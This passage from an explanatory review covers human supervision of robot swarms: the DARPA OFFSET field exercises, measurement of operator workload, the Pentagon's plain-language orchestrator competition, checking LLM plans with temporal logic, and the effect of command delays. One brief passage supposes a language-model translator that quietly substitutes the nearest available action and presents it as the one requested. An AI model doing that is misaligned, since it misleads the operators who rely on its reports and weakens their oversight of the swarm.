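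The one operator worked as part of a team. A commander decided what the swarm should do, and the operator translated those decisions into tactics. A third person monitored the network and the health of individual robots and could fix faults remotely. A fourth managed the work on the ground, where eight or nine people placed, recovered and repaired vehicles. With a network engineer, that makes 13 or 14 people, or roughly one for every 13 robots. Taranta and colleagues expect to need fewer helpers as the robots improve, and some of the helpers were there for safety. One person could issue all the tactics, but these people were experts on RISE, so the exercise gives little evidence of how a soldier with a few weeks of training would have done.

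The robots also did less than the scenario required. The scenario had four phases, from reconnaissance through isolating the targets to raiding buildings and seizing ground. The ground vehicles could not locate themselves precisely enough to drive through a doorway, so the team took part mainly in the first phase. The team tried to engage enemies and break into buildings, but these attempts often failed because of errors in positioning and sensing. When a robot failed at a task, another had to take over, or the commander had to change the plan. At times the operator had no suitable order left to give, and robots stood idle.

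These failures came mostly from the robots, but they affected the library too. The team used only 13 tactics at the event, two of them with simulated sensors. Taranta and colleagues write that more capable robots would have required more tactics, especially for coordinated assaults and for securing buildings. The exercise therefore mainly tested how well one operator could command more than 150 robots to search an area, the kind of order that is easiest to divide among many machines.

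The exercise also left out a difficult part of searching, which is identifying what the robots find. The organisers put 1,901 printed square codes, similar to QR codes, around the town to represent enemies, medics, bombs and harmless objects. A robot could read from afar that a code stood for a person, and from closer up whether that person was hostile. Because real people don't carry such codes, the exercise doesn't show how often a swarm would have reported a civilian as an enemy and left the operator to act on that report.

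### Whose intention does a tactic carry?

An operator who accepts a tactic's default values carries out choices that other people made months earlier, perhaps with another town in mind. Verbruggen's comparison of two missile systems suggests that this is less serious when a system can be tailored to the mission. Aegis and Patriot both have human crews, but Aegis can be tailored further, so it is said to carry out its commander's intent, while Patriot carries out that of its designers and testers.

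By this standard, RISE lies between Patriot and Aegis. Its library of tactics resembles Patriot's pre-programmed modes, but its mission plans resemble the doctrine that an Aegis commander writes for each mission. Before each run at Fort Campbell, the commander and operator had about an hour to plan that day's areas, routes, no-go zones and sequence of tactics. They could decide where the swarm went and in what order, but the designers had largely decided how it searched once it got there.

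Northrop Grumman's team also changed the library itself during the exercise. A tactic called Safe Land originally made a drone with a low battery land at any unobstructed spot nearby, so people had to collect aircraft from all over the town. The team created a new kind of mark, the recovery point, and rewrote the tactic so that drones would land there if the operator had placed one. The team wrote the change and tested it in simulation within two hours, and more than 70 aircraft flew with it the same day.

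This is good evidence that designers can revise a tactic after their first version. RISE helped by keeping tactics separate from the code that runs on the robots. A complete version of Hold Position takes about 60 lines of Python, comments included. When someone adds a tactic, PyC2 sends its description to the operator's screen, which can then recognize the new gesture and display the right settings. Taranta and colleagues say this cut the time needed to develop a tactic from weeks to hours.

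But the developers themselves made the change. Northrop Grumman's team had written RISE, and it also supplied the commander, the operator and the engineer at Fort Campbell. When the people in the field were unhappy with how drones landed, they could change the code themselves or ask colleagues who knew it. A soldier who received RISE as a finished product could place a recovery point, but could not have created that feature with the mouse and the settings window.

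An army could narrow this gap by sending a programmer with each unit, which would make writing tactics more like writing an Aegis doctrine. This is realistic, because the RISE team designed PyC2 for people who know tactics but not robotics. However, the testers whose intent Patriot is said to embody had time to look for ways a mode could go wrong, and two hours of simulation are too short for much of that. A mistake in a landing rule may at worst break some drones, but a mistake in a rule about when a robot may attack could do much more serious harm.

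Operators also don't always customize a system when they can. RISE let operators choose their own gestures so that they could pick ones they would remember. But the team used the gestures that each feature's engineer had chosen, and its members sometimes had trouble remembering them.

### Commands in plain language

Software that turns ordinary sentences into instructions for a swarm might let operators give tailored orders without a programmer. This is the idea behind the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a Pentagon competition with up to $100 million in awards. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the American military, launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, the aim is for one operator to direct many different uncrewed vehicles, including ones not designed to work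 together. Commanders would express their intent by voice, text or touch instead of through menus and programming. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group at the time, said they should be able to state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want "through plain language".

The competition runs in rounds of increasing difficulty, and companies that fail a round drop out. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon’s drone swarm competition*, a Bloomberg report from February 2026, describes a first phase limited to software, followed by tests on real vehicles. Later stages require sharing information about targets and ultimately "launch to termination". The best performers can go straight to contracts for large-scale use.

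The Pentagon gave "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east" as an example of a command (a USV is an uncrewed boat). This is easy to translate because it specifies the vehicles, distance and direction, and a tactic with three settings could do the same job. "Find out whether anyone is using the harbour" would be harder, because somebody or something has to decide which boats and drones to send, how close they may go, how long they should watch and what counts as using the harbour. In RISE, designers set default values for choices like these, and the operator could at least see many of them in a window. A language model might make these choices differently each time, and the operator would need to see them to know what order the swarm had received.

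Plain-language commands don't remove the need for a library either, because the software can translate them only into actions that engineers have programmed the vehicles to carry out. Plain language may help operators combine existing actions in new ways, as RISE's chains of tactics did with icons, and it spares them from learning gestures. If an operator asks for something the vehicles can't do, the software might refuse, or it might substitute the nearest available action and present it as the one requested. Such a substitution would be worse than a menu, where the operator can see that the action is missing.

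OpenAI's part in the competition illustrates how hard it is to separate translation from decision-making. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. Another person said the companies would get only its open-source model, not its most advanced ones. OpenAI did not submit its own bid. A spokesperson said two of its partners had included the open-source model in theirs, and called OpenAI's involvement cursory.

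One of those bids came from a group led by Applied Intuition, which also leads one of the consortia in the British Army's trials. According to a document that Bloomberg saw, Applied Intuition supplies the interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation handles the integration, and a start-up called Noda AI provides the software that controls the drones. A diagram puts OpenAI's software between the human and the machines, in a box labelled "Orchestrator". This position is consistent with a translator's role, but software placed there determines which order the drones receive, even if it doesn't control how they fly.

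Some defence officials worried about this and wanted to confine generative AI to translation. Several people warned against letting it turn speech into operational decisions without a human involved. Translating and deciding are easy to tell apart for the order to the boats. In the harbour example, however, a translator that fills in the distance and the duration has already made operational decisions. Software could show the operator the completed order and wait for approval, as the RISE window did, but that would sacrifice some of the speed that the Pentagon hopes to gain.

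In a statement late in 2026, the department said it was moving forward with the orchestrator and would publish results once the competition ended. Bloomberg had described the competition as a six-month contest, so it appears to have taken longer than planned. The department said evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could integrate different vehicles. Neither criterion measures whether the vehicles did what the operator meant. A system that misunderstands one order in twenty could still score well on both, particularly if the operator doesn't notice.

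### Checking a language model's plan with logic

Researchers have begun looking for ways to catch such errors automatically. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let a language model plan the steps of a mission but not the order of the main tasks. Their scenario is an accident at a chemical plant, where drones, wheeled and tracked vehicles and legged robots look for fires, leaks and injured people.

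Before the mission, experts read written emergency plans and express them as formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", and ◇ means "now or at some later moment". Most of the rules have the form

$$\Box\,(\text{event} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{response})$$

In words, whenever the event occurs, the response must follow sooner or later. The rule for a high-voltage fire is more detailed:

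$$\Box\,\big(\text{high-voltage fire} \rightarrow (\text{inspect} \land \Diamond(\text{cut power} \land \Diamond\,\text{extinguish}))\big)$$

It requires the robots to inspect the fire, to cut the power at some point, and to extinguish the fire then or later.

A program converts the formulas into an automaton, which is a set of states connected by arrows. Each completed task moves the mission along an arrow to a new state, and states that fulfill the rules are called accepting states. The planner searches for sequences of tasks that reach an accepting state and divides the tasks among groups of robots. During the mission, the software keeps track of the states the mission could be in. If none of them has a path to an accepting state, the mission can no longer satisfy the rules. In a test with real robots, the planner put casualties first and major fires second, then let the robots deal with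 a minor fire and a leaking tank at the same time.

The language model breaks each task into steps. It receives the emergency plan that best matches the task and a list of what the robots can do, then proposes several sequences of steps. The operator can discuss these with the model by text or voice and choose one. Another program then assigns the steps to individual robots. Operators can also correct the labels that the camera software gives to objects, drag tasks from one robot to another and draw areas to explore.

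Language models working alone are bad at checking the order and timing of tasks over long missions, so the logic checks these against rules that experts wrote beforehand. In simulations with 40 robots, the combined system completed 96 per cent of tasks, while the best of the other planners Chen and colleagues tested completed 76 per cent.

It cannot check whether the facts it receives are true. Suppose the camera software labels a high-voltage fire as burning liquid. The emergency plan for hot liquids recommends covering the flames or, if no cover is available, spraying water. Robots that inspect the scene and then spray water on live electrical equipment would fully satisfy the rule for liquids. A mistake about which object the operator meant can also go undetected. If someone asks for the north tank and the robots go to the south one, they can still inspect, cool, repair and monitor that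 tank in the right order.

The logic also leaves out what the person in charge wants on the day, unless someone has written it as a formula. An operator might say "leave the tank until the ambulance has gone". If the language model misses that condition, its plan still breaks no rule, because no expert wrote a rule about ambulances.

The formulas can also differ from the plans they are meant to express. The written plan for high-voltage fires recommends cutting the power and offers foam as an alternative, whereas the formula requires the robots to cut the power and extinguish the fire. The formula is stricter, which may well have been deliberate. But it is also looser than it looks, because it requires an attempt to extinguish the fire once the power is off but doesn't forbid an earlier one. Robots that sprayed first, then cut the power and sprayed again would comply. An automaton built from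 this formula would accept that plan as well as one that cut the power before any spraying, and only a person who knows why the power should be off first would object. The experts who write rules in temporal logic are in much the same position as the designers of tactics.

Even a correct plan can fail in practice. The system assumes that robots can carry out steps such as fetching water, but Chen and colleagues admit this is optimistic, because legged robots struggle to handle equipment on rough ground and drones can carry little. The ground vehicles at Fort Campbell similarly had trouble with doorways. The system also assumes uninterrupted radio contact.

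People catch some of the mistakes that the logic misses. When Chen and colleagues removed the human checks, the quality of the plans, scored against experts' solutions, fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the number of completed tasks dropped from about 98 to 57. But these checks take work. During an 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, the operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds, mostly to identify objects or confirm their labels. In the test with real robots, three operators supervising eight machines made about 50 inputs in ten minutes.

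Even so, planning with the system took much less effort than planning by hand. Eighteen volunteers, three of them with relevant professional experience, tried both methods in three scenarios of increasing difficulty. The 15 non-specialists needed 48 seconds for a plan with the system and 101 by hand. Across all participants, interventions fell by 77 per cent and workload, measured by questionnaire, fell by 49 per cent. The paper's abstract describes the 49 per cent as a drop in physiological stress, but the results section reports a drop in stress of about 11 per cent, based on heart rate and skin response. Because the comparison was with fully manual planning, it shows the benefit of the whole system, not of the logic in particular.

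Fewer interventions are not always a good sign, either. The three specialists intervened more often than the others, 1.1 times on average compared with 0.3, and their plans scored higher, 9.8 compared with 9.0. Chen and colleagues attributed the others' lower rate of intervention to their unfamiliarity with the subject.

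## One commander and more than 100 robots: measuring mental workload

The number of commands an operator gives is a poor measure of how hard the operator is working. An operator may spend a minute finding out why ten drones have stopped and then press a single button. Researchers therefore measure workload, the mental demand a task places on a person, by asking the person or recording signals from the body.

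The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a widely used questionnaire that also featured in the sheepdog game. After a task, people rate its mental and physical demands, the time pressure, their effort, their frustration and how well they think they did. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, point out that these ratings come too late for software meant to help an operator during a mission. A single rating of a quiet two-hour shift can also hide ten frantic minutes. Researchers can ask for ratings during the task instead, but each question interrupts the work, and a very busy operator may not answer.

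Measuring body signals avoids interrupting the operator. A chest strap can record heart rate, breathing and the small variations in time between heartbeats, all of which tend to change when people work harder. But they also change when people are frightened, tired or moving about. Brain-wave recordings and eye tracking give more direct information about attention, but the equipment is hard to use outside a laboratory.

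The two kinds of measure can give quite different results. In the chemical-plant experiments by Chen and colleagues, the questionnaire showed a much larger drop than the body signals did.

### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage at an acceptable level of performance. A simple formula estimates it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time measures a robot's neglect tolerance, which is how long it can work alone before its performance drops too far. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working properly again.

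$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

If a robot can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to nine other robots during the 90 seconds. Adding the first robot gives a fan-out of 90/10 + 1 = 10.

This figure is optimistic even for robots that work independently. If the operator also needs 5 seconds to recall what each robot was doing, each interaction takes 15 seconds and fan-out drops to 7. The figure also holds only if the robots need help at different times. If all ten get stuck just after take-off, the last one waits 90 seconds.

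When robots coordinate and the operator addresses groups, it is no longer clear which numbers to use in the formula. Suppose an operator needs 10 seconds to send five drones to inspect a building, and the group then needs no help for 90 seconds. The formula gives ten groups, or 50 drones. With 20 drones in each group it gives 200, although the operator does the same work. The result depends mostly on how many robots the designers allow a single command to direct.

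Neglect time also depends on how many robots there are, because they get in each other's way. If crowding makes each group need help after 40 seconds instead of 90, the operator can manage only five groups. Adding robots can therefore reduce the number of groups one person can manage. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define a universal limit, because fan-out varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

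### Two commanders at Fort Campbell

If a formula cannot settle how many robots one person can command, field measurements may help. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two people who commanded a swarm at the final OFFSET exercise. They answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

The two belonged to CCAST, the rival to Northrop Grumman's team. The defence company Raytheon BBN led CCAST, which included members from Oregon State University and the research company SIFT. CCAST's drones and ground vehicles were small commercial models that cost about $750 to $3,900 each.

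The operator, whom the team called the swarm commander, worked on the second floor of an unheated building and could not see the robots. A virtual-reality headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the commander could turn, enlarge and move with two hand controllers. A central program, the dispatcher, translated the commander's commands into instructions for the robots. If the commander did not name particular robots, the dispatcher chose suitable ones near the target. The team also wrote mission plans in advance, which the commander could start one part at a time.

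Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. They were proficient video-game players and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams and colleagues collected workload data in twelve shifts, usually with one person in command. Because of rain, four shifts took place in a hotel conference room with simulated robots. The other eight were at the training site, mostly with a mix of real and simulated robots.

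Each commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded how fast, how loudly and at what pitch they spoke. A meter on the table measured noise. About every ten minutes, an experimenter asked the commander to rate their stress, fatigue and different kinds of workload from 1 to 7.

Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's overall workload from five components: thinking, seeing, hearing, speaking and physical effort. It counted an estimate of 60 or more as overload and one of 25 or less as underload. These thresholds came from earlier laboratory work, and Adams and colleagues did not test whether the commanders made more mistakes above 60.

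The sensors could not measure all five components. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, and equipment faults left gaps in the speech data. To fill the gaps, the researchers used average values from a computer model of one person supervising a single large aircraft:

$$W = 100 \times \frac{R + M}{70.4}$$

Here *W* is the overall workload, *R* is the combined contribution of the components the software could estimate from sensor data, and *M* is the contribution filled in from the model. The number 70.4 is the highest overall workload in the model. The noise meter also failed much of the time, so the researchers replaced its missing readings with random values based on the good ones.

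The estimates averaged about 47. Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 per cent, were in the overload range. At one estimate every five seconds, that comes to about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Eight of the twelve shifts included some overload, and the longest unbroken spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. One of the two commanders accounted for 263 of the 377 overload estimates.

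The true share could be higher or lower. A person following dozens of moving symbols probably has more to look at than someone supervising one aircraft, so the model may have understated the visual demand. But stress appears to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. During one period of overload, the software estimated a commander's physical workload at 63, although the commander was not moving enough to explain that value.

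### What caused the overload

The number of robots explains little of the overload. On 17 November, high winds and a failing radio network kept almost all the real robots on the ground for the first 90 minutes of a shift. The study's longest spell of overload came during this period, while the team was restarting its software and the commander was trying to issue tactics that did not go through. About half an hour later, the same commander was directing more than 100 simulated robots, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range.

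The busiest shift was on 16 November, when distinguished visitors watched for the first 35 minutes. The team wanted to launch all 91 of its real robots at once and keep as many as possible moving. About 16 per cent of the workload estimates in those 35 minutes were in the overload range, compared with 5 per cent in the rest of the shift. Workload peaked while the commander was trying to find out which drones were still stuck above the launch area and whether returning drones had finished their tasks or been put out of action by simulated enemies.

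Both commanders said that choosing individual robots for a tactic increased their workload. They had to check one robot after another until they found enough with the right equipment, and could not think about the wider mission while they did so. One felt "red lined" when this went on continuously. The dispatcher normally made these choices, but it did not distinguish between real and simulated drones. When the team wanted to launch only simulated drones, the commander had to select them by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew among the real ones.

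Talking to colleagues also took effort, because the commanders had to turn their attention away from the virtual town and then find their place in it again. Placing a ground vehicle within a couple of feet of an object was laborious too. One commander described having to allow for errors in the positions of both the vehicle and the object, and for how the route-planning software tended to behave.

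The table compares the sensor-based estimates with the commanders' own ratings at five moments, both converted to 100-point scales. The last two rows are from a different commander.

| Time | What was happening | Estimated workload | Commander's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, 10:20 | Issuing tactics to many robots | 59 | 45 |
| 16 November, 10:43 | Working out which robots were still active | 61 | 39 |
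| 17 November, 13:10 | Issuing tactics to a growing simulated swarm | 51 | 33 |
| 18 November, 14:20 | Waiting for a colleague to start the mission plan | 36 | 44 |
| 18 November, 15:00 | Dealing with a stuttering display | 44 | 55 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the software gave each component equal weight while the commanders chose their own weights. The columns moved in different directions between 10:20 and 10:43, when the estimate rose slightly and the commander's rating fell. The ratings also missed the worst moments. The experimenter had planned to ask for one at 12:40 on 17 November, when the estimate was high, but a distraction prevented it.

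### How blocked drones create work

Much of the commander's work on the visitors' day came from drones blocking one another. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, by Brown and Adams (2023), explains how this happens. The organisers deliberately kept the launch area small, and satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres. At Fort Campbell, the team had hoped to bring 240 robots, but the area planned before the exercise had room for only 206 at the team's minimum safety distances.

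After take-off, each drone climbs and looks for a clear path to its target. If other drones are in the way, it hovers and restarts its path planning every ten seconds until it finds a path or its battery runs low. Batteries last only 10 to 20 minutes. The commander can order a "nudge", which makes the drone change height slightly and try again. If this doesn't help, the commander can stop the drone's task and send it home or somewhere else.

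Brown and Adams simulated launches of 60 drones sent in groups of five to inspect twelve buildings. They varied the distance between drones on the ground and the number of takeoff waves, and ran 800 trials at each of two training sites. Most blockages occurred in or near the launch area, shortly after a wave took off. For one set of buildings, the worst arrangement placed the drones 2 metres apart and launched them all together, and new blockages kept appearing for 18 minutes. The best placed them 5 metres apart and launched them in two waves, and new blockages stopped after about six minutes.

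Launching the drones in more waves did not always reduce congestion. For one set of buildings, four or six waves caused more blockages than two or three, but for another set at the same site, extra waves either reduced congestion or made no difference. The most congested launches sometimes had fewer blockages that lasted much longer, so a commander who saw only a count of blocked drones could mistake a serious jam for a mild one.

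These simulations left out the commander, so they show when drones would need help but not how much work helping them takes. The visitors' day provides some evidence of that work. Commanders normally gave the drones time to clear blockages themselves, but that day the commander began issuing new tactics within minutes to get the swarm moving. Workload rose into the overload range. Later tactics that launched more drones also caused more blockages, so some of the commander's new work resulted from earlier commands.

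### Can one person supervise 100 robots?

Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reported that one person could supervise more than 100 robots without "undue workload". The measurements support the narrower claim that two experts each managed a large mixed swarm, with estimated workload usually below a threshold taken from other tasks.

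No single commander had 100 real robots in action during any shift with workload data. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 74 different real robots in the first 35 minutes. The total later reached 103, but the team had only 91 real robots that day, so at least 12 were simulated. Simulated robots were easier to command in one important way, because they could not block one another. On the final day, the team placed 140 real robots in the launch area, but two commanders shared the work.

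The number is still plausible, because Northrop Grumman's operator commanded even more real robots at the same exercise, though without comparable workload measurements. The evidence about who could do the job is weaker. Adams and colleagues had only two participants, so they could not estimate how much people differ. Both participants, like Northrop Grumman's operator, were also experts on their own team's system.

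The commander also had help from several people, who set up the robots, changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the dispatcher. When simulated enemies had put many drones out of action, someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive them. A colleague often told the commander which tactics to issue, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. A lone operator would also have had to do this work or leave it undone.

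The main limit on the claim is that the commander could follow the mission without judging each robot's actions. The robots identified the site's printed codes by looking them up in a table, and some then responded automatically, for instance by "securing" a simulated enemy. The interface showed the commander only the most relevant finds.

If each of 100 robots reported one possible enemy every ten minutes, the operator would receive ten reports a minute. At 15 seconds per report, checking them would take two and a half minutes. One person may therefore be able to send 100 robots to search a town, but could not approve everything they do there.

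Adams and colleagues expect workload to rise if robots have to recognise real objects, because the commander would then face false alarms or have to consider how confident the software was. Live video might help, but watching it would add work. The team had tried video at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the images were poor and radio capacity was limited.

### When the swarm changes size

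The number of robots under command also changed constantly at Fort Campbell, as drones ran low on power, were put out of action or rejoined the mission. Hunt and colleagues studied how such changes affect workload. Their task was much simpler than the one the two commanders faced, and they tested many more people.

Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flocking across a map. The drones came in four colours, and one drone disappeared two to four seconds into the clip. Participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In one study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the other, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16 between clips.

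Small decreases in swarm size tended to leave workload raised. People who had just watched 12 drones tended to give a clip of 10 workload ratings as high as, or higher than, those from people who had watched 10 both times. After a small increase, a swarm felt no harder than one that had stayed the same size, or even easier. Both effects disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Hunt and colleagues suggest that large changes startle people and reset their sense of how hard the task is.

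Alternatively, people may repeat their previous answer when two clips look similar. Someone who has just rated 12 drones as a 5 may give 10 drones a 5 as well, which would look like leftover workload. With a jump from 8 drones to 24, the difference is too obvious for people to repeat their rating. The experiments relied on ratings, so they cannot separate the two explanations, and body signals would have been useful.

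The samples were also small, and Hunt and colleagues report standard errors but no significance tests. In the preprint's list of hypotheses, they expected larger jumps to move workload further from its usual level. In the published version, they predicted a return towards that level, which is what the results appear to show. The finding about large jumps is therefore better treated as an idea for a new experiment than as a confirmed prediction.

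Hunt and colleagues advise designers to add robots gradually and to consider larger changes when they want to clear leftover workload. Larger changes make more sense for removing robots than for adding them. When the swarm grew by eight drones at once, participants identified the missing drone less accurately than when its size stayed the same, and some described sudden increases as stressful. The task also covered only monitoring, much of which software can do. It did not include choosing tactics, which occupied the commanders at Fort Campbell.

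### Too little work

Underload can also harm performance, because a bored operator may lose track of the swarm and have to catch up when something goes wrong. Catching up can be demanding. The longest overload on the visitors' day, 3 minutes and 35 seconds, came while the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries. That commander had been busy all along, so an operator who had stopped watching would probably have found this harder.

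Adams and colleagues recorded no underload, but their method was unlikely to detect it. At 14:20 on the final day, one commander was only waiting for the other to start the mission plan. The estimate for thinking was just 12, but overall workload was 36, well above the underload threshold of 25. The values for seeing and speaking came from the model, and the value for hearing relied on substitute noise readings. These components kept the total up however little the commander did.

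The exercise was also a poor place to look for boredom. Shifts lasted one to three and a half hours, equipment kept failing, and the robots ran into simulated enemies soon after leaving the launch area. A swarm patrolling a quiet harbour all night would be a better test. Keeping its operator steadily busy may not be the best solution, however. Hunt and colleagues mention earlier research on drone control in which people performed better when their workload varied than when it stayed constant.

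### Grouped displays and adaptive automation

Grouped displays reduce the number of things an operator has to follow. The CCAST interface gave robots carrying out the same tactic the same colour and a single handle, and showed a robot's details only when the commander pointed at it. Other displays replace individual robots with a heat map of where the swarm is densest. Hunt and colleagues report that such displays can reduce workload, but that operators often still want to see individual robots, for instance to find out what has gone wrong with one.

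The experience at Fort Campbell fits both points. The commanders worked mostly with groups, and their workload was usually moderate. Finding a particular blocked drone and telling real robots from simulated ones were among their most demanding tasks, and the group view did not give them what they needed for either. However, they never worked without the group view, so the exercise doesn't show how much it helped.

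With adaptive automation, software estimates the operator's workload, takes over some tasks when the workload is too high, and hands some back when it is too low. Adams and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which this improved performance. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft by tracking a target, monitoring systems, managing resources and handling communications, while the software estimated their workload with the same method used at Fort Campbell.

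This probably would not have worked as well for the swarm commanders. In the laboratory, the researchers knew which tasks participants were doing, which makes the estimates more accurate. At Fort Campbell the software lacked this information, and a commander who was merely nervous in front of visitors could have triggered a takeover. Because the estimates never fell to 25, the software might also never have handed any work back.

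Automation could not have taken over some of the work that caused overload. While the radio network was down, software could not have commanded the robots any better than a person. The commanders sometimes picked out simulated drones by hand because they could not trust the automatic dispatcher to leave the real ones on the ground. Handing that job back to the dispatcher would have lowered the commander's workload but put the safety crew at risk.

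## When waiting works better than commanding: experiments on timing and delay

On the busiest day at Fort Campbell, the commander sent new tactics within minutes of the previous ones, and some of the new tactics added to the jam of blocked drones. The exercise cannot show whether leaving the drones alone would have been quicker. Researchers have studied this question since 2012 in simpler swarms, most of them simulated.

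### How a second command can undo the first

Suppose an operator orders a group of robots to drive north. Their estimates of where north is differ, so they set off in different directions. To correct this, each robot watches its neighbours' headings and adopts the average of those and its own. It repeats this until the group agrees.

Suppose three robots are in a row, and the outer two can see only the middle one. At first they head 60 degrees right of north, due north, and 30 degrees left of north. After one round of averaging, they head 30 degrees right, 10 degrees right and 15 degrees left, so the spread has fallen from 90 degrees to 45. After three rounds it is about 11 degrees, and the robots eventually settle on a shared heading about 9 degrees right of north. If the operator sends a new heading after the first round, each robot starts again from its own faulty estimate of north, and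 the spread returns to 90 degrees.

Meanwhile, the robots drift apart. Two robots moving at half a metre per second, with headings that differ by 90 degrees, separate by about 0.7 metres every second. If they can see only four metres, they lose sight of each other within six seconds and can no longer average their headings directly. The group may then split into parts that settle on different directions. Kolling and colleagues note that delays in coordination, errors in motion and sensing, and outside disturbances make this more likely.

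### Neglect benevolence defined

In some swarms, waiting before giving the next command produces a better result. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) named this property "neglect benevolence" in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. Neglect tolerance, by contrast, assumes that a robot's performance can only decline while the operator is busy elsewhere.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, turned the idea into a formal definition, which Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, later summarised. Suppose the mission changes and the operator has one new command to give. Let *T*(*s*) be the total time the swarm needs to reach its new goal if the command takes effect after a wait of *s*. The swarm's present state is neglect benevolent if

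$$T(s) < T(0)\quad\text{for some } s>0$$

A swarm exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. Performance can be measured by something other than time. In one of Sycara's examples, it could be the number of robots that arrive. The swarm split and only four robots reached the new goal when the operator redirected it immediately, but all of them reached it when the operator gave the command later.

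An invented example in one dimension shows how waiting can save time. A group travels along a line from 0 towards 10 and slows down as it gets closer:

$$x(t) = 10\,(1-e^{-t})$$

Just as the group sets off, its goal changes to 5. Once the new command takes effect, the group approaches 5 at the same rate, so its remaining distance shrinks by a factor of *e* in each unit of time. The group counts as having arrived when it is within 0.1 of the goal.

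If the operator switches goals at once, the remaining distance is 5*e*⁻ᵗ, which falls to 0.1 after ln 50, or about 3.9 time units. If the operator waits, the old command carries the group to 4.9 in about 0.67 time units, almost six times faster. The operator can then give the new command to keep the group near 5. The old command is faster because it aims beyond 5, so the group is still moving quickly when it reaches the halfway point.

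For a command that takes effect at any other moment, outside the brief period when the group is within 0.1 of the goal, the total time is the wait plus the time needed to close the remaining gap:

$$T(s) = s + \ln\frac{|5-10e^{-s}|}{0.1} = \ln\big(50\,|e^{s}-2|\big)$$

| New command takes effect at | Group's position then | Total time to reach 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 0.19 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
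| 0.67 | 4.9 | 0.67 |
| 1.10 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| 1.19 | 7.0 | 4.2 |

In the last row, the operator means the command to take effect as the group passes 5, at time 0.69, but an unexpected delay makes it arrive 0.5 late. By then the group has reached 7 and has to come back, which takes longer in total than if the operator had never waited. A command that arrives 0.5 too early does less harm, as the second row shows, so an operator who is unsure of the delay has a reason to send the command a little early.

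This illustration leaves out robots that disagree or lose contact. The benefit of waiting also depends on how the group moves and where the new goal lies. At constant speed, the group would reach 5 at the same moment under either command, so switching early would not delay it. If the new goal were −5, the old command would carry the group further from it, and the operator should switch at once.

### Forty robots and a ten-second delay

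*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) reports the main experiment on delay. Twenty-one people from the Pittsburgh area used 40 simulated robots to search for 40 coloured targets in an open square, 100 metres on each side. Participants had a worksheet showing which of the square's six regions held many targets and which held few. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a scattered swarm found little.

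Participants had three commands. "Stop" switched off the motors. "Heading" gave all robots the same direction to travel. Each robot's initial heading had a large random error, often 60 degrees or more, which it then corrected by averaging with its neighbours every two seconds. "Apply constraints" made robots move apart if they were closer than 1.5 metres and back together if they were more than 3 metres apart.

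The constraints kept the group together but interfered with the averaging. Each robot worked out its neighbours' headings from their successive positions, so a neighbour that moved sideways to make room appeared to have changed course. Walker and colleagues therefore let the participants decide when the headings had settled enough to apply the constraints.

Everyone completed three searches, in random order. One had no communication delay. In another, commands took ten seconds to reach the robots, and the robots' positions took ten seconds to reach the screen. By the time a command arrived, a robot driving at half a metre per second could be 10 metres from where the operator had seen it when giving the order. The third search had the same delays but added a predictive display, which showed a pale shadow of each robot up to 20 seconds ahead of its displayed position. The software extrapolated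 from the robot's current heading and speed, but only up to the moment when the operator's latest command would take effect.

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Target-rich area covered (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Heading commands | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

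The delay significantly reduced both the number of targets found and the coverage of the target-rich regions. With the predictive display, neither result differed significantly from the search without delay. However, average performance with the display made up about two thirds of the loss in targets and half of the loss in coverage, and Walker and colleagues did not report a direct comparison between the delayed searches with and without it. Their conclusion that the display removed the problem is therefore a little too strong. The display probably helped, even though its forecast was only a straight line that did not account for how the robots would average their headings.

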